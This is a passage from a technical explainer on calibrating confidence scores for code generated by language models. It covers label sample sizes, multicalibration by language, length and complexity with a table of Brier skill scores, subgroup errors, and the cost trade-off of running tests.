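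A random sample also has to contain both outcomes. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) recalibrates emotion classifiers on new collections of text. For one collection, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full set. For another, where many emotions were rare, small samples often contained no positive examples, but 25 labels were nearly enough when the sample was guaranteed to include both classes. For a third, more labels hardly reduced the error, so a shortage of labels was not the main problem. Random samples could also lack positive examples for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, where its pass rate is 6.5% and a sample of 25 programs has a 19% chance of containing no correct one.

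Thresholds need somewhat larger samples. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each human language in text classification, with a guarantee meant to hold for 90% of texts. With 20 labels per language, it held for 90% of texts on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. The standard deviation fell to about 3 points with 100 labels and 2 with 200. The share of texts for which the guarantee held dropped to 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic when the labels came from one dataset's official development split and the test texts from its test split.

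None of these label counts comes from generated programs. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of calibration in code editors, used over 24 million interactions to predict whether developers would accept a suggestion. Applying a single Platt scaling to all users did not consistently make the confidence more useful, but separate scalings for individual users could help, given enough data on each. Acceptance isn't the same as passing tests, but the result suggests that one mapping may not suit every setting where people use a model.

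Labels can also be used to check whether the ranking is worth rescaling, though less precisely. With 25 passing and 25 failing programs, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about ±0.15. A team could therefore fit a decent-looking rescaling on 50 labels without knowing whether the score still separates passing programs from failing ones.

### Calibrating within groups

A score can be calibrated overall but wrong for every language. Suppose a system assigns a score of 0.70 to each program in a set with twice as many Python programs as Rust programs. If 90% of the Python programs and 30% of the Rust programs pass, 70% pass overall, which matches the score. If the set instead had twice as many Rust programs as Python programs, only 50% would pass.

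Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap, so a program can belong to "Rust", "long" and "hard" at once. For a group g, the error is

E(g) = Σₘ P(m | g) · (pass rate − confidence)²,

where m runs over bins of similar confidence and the gap is for programs in both the bin and the group. The usual requirement is E(g) < α / P(g) for every group, which allows rare groups a larger error.

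One algorithm finds the combination of group and score bin that contributes most to the calibration error, shifts the scores in it by the gap between their average and the fraction of answers that are correct, and repeats. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, warn that it can overfit because some combinations contain very few examples. Their version uses wider, overlapping bins and stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer improves.

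Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, tested this on Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They defined groups by programming language, code length and complexity, and used difficulty labels in place of complexity where a benchmark had them. The starting score was the average token probability over the whole response. The table gives Brier skill scores. Its last column shows Detommaso and colleagues' version, and the column before it shows a simpler method that adds one constant per group.

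| Benchmark and model | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | One constant per group | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E, gpt-oss | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek distilled | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
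| McEval (40 languages), Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| McEval, gpt-oss | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| McEval, DeepSeek distilled | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Multicalibration beat Platt scaling in every row, by 0.20 on average, but one constant per group was enough to get most of that gain. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs on McEval, the error E was 0.25 after Platt scaling, equivalent to a typical gap of 50 percentage points, and 0.036 after multicalibration, or about 19 points. Among groupings used alone, language helped most and complexity least.

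The 0.76 for gpt-oss probably comes from detecting responses without usable code, which made up most of its failures. Of the responses with usable code, 91% passed. A group based on code length can identify the empty responses, but a parser can do the same. Qwen3-Coder's result is more convincing because multicalibration still scored 0.42 with such responses removed, compared with 0.28 for a method that rescales each bin without using groups.

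Group information can also improve the ranking, because it moves all Rust programs down relative to Python programs. It helps little in choosing among programs written for the same problem in the same language, because the only group information that differs between them is length and complexity.

A multicalibrated score stays calibrated if only the proportions of the groups change and programs within each group behave as before. This is the only kind of shift it covers. A language missing from the calibration data has no correction of its own, and a correction for Python based on contest problems may be wrong for Python library tasks. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges calibrated and tested on different problems from the same benchmark, so their results don't show how the method performs on new tasks.

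Calibrating confidence by group can leave large errors in subgroups that nobody listed. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) calibrated Qwen3-8B's confidence by topic. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70% to 80%, 74.7% were correct, as expected. But accuracy was only 50.0% for answers reached after reasoning through several plausible options, compared with 90.6% for the rest. If the less accurate group grew from about 39% of these answers to 80%, overall accuracy would fall to 58% with no change in confidence. The questions were quiz-style, but programming tasks could contain similar groups.

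### When to run tests instead

Tests examine the program itself, so they still work when the score's ranking has failed. Take the earlier benefit b for a correct program and loss c for a wrong one, and let testing cost t per program. If the tests catch every error, testing a program with probability p of being correct is worth p·b − t. That beats both withholding it and accepting it untested when

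t / b < p < 1 − t / c.

With b = 1, c = 4 and t = 0.1, testing is worthwhile for any program with a probability between 0.10 and 0.975, so even a badly calibrated score would rarely change the decision. At t = 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.875, and a badly calibrated score is more likely to change it.

The next table applies these values to the earlier example of 100 C++ programs with a 24% pass rate and a test cost of 0.1. The threshold accepts 60% of correct programs in both columns, and it accepts 5% of wrong programs in the first column and 15% in the second. The weak tests miss 30% of wrong programs, regardless of the programs' scores.

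| Rule | Net value, 5% of wrong programs accepted | Net value, 15% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept by score alone | −0.8 | −31.2 |
| Accept by score, then run thorough tests | +12.6 | +11.8 |
| Accept by score, then run weak tests | +8.0 | −1.9 |
| Run thorough tests on every program | +14.0 | +14.0 |
| Run weak tests on every program | −77.2 | −77.2 |

The score is almost unnecessary when tests are thorough and running them subtracts little from the payoff. With weak tests, the score still matters a great deal, because 76 of the 100 programs are wrong and the tests alone miss 23 of them. Without a score, the tests would have to catch about 95% of the wrong programs to break even. If running thorough tests subtracts 0.5 per program, testing every program gives a net loss of 26, while testing only those above the threshold gives a net gain of 5.3 or 1.5.

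A team facing a new kind of task can start by testing a random sample of 100 to 200 programs, one per task. The results show the new pass rate and roughly how well the score still ranks programs, and the team can also use them as labels for refitting. The sample has to include programs that the old threshold would reject, because otherwise the team can't learn how many of those are correct.
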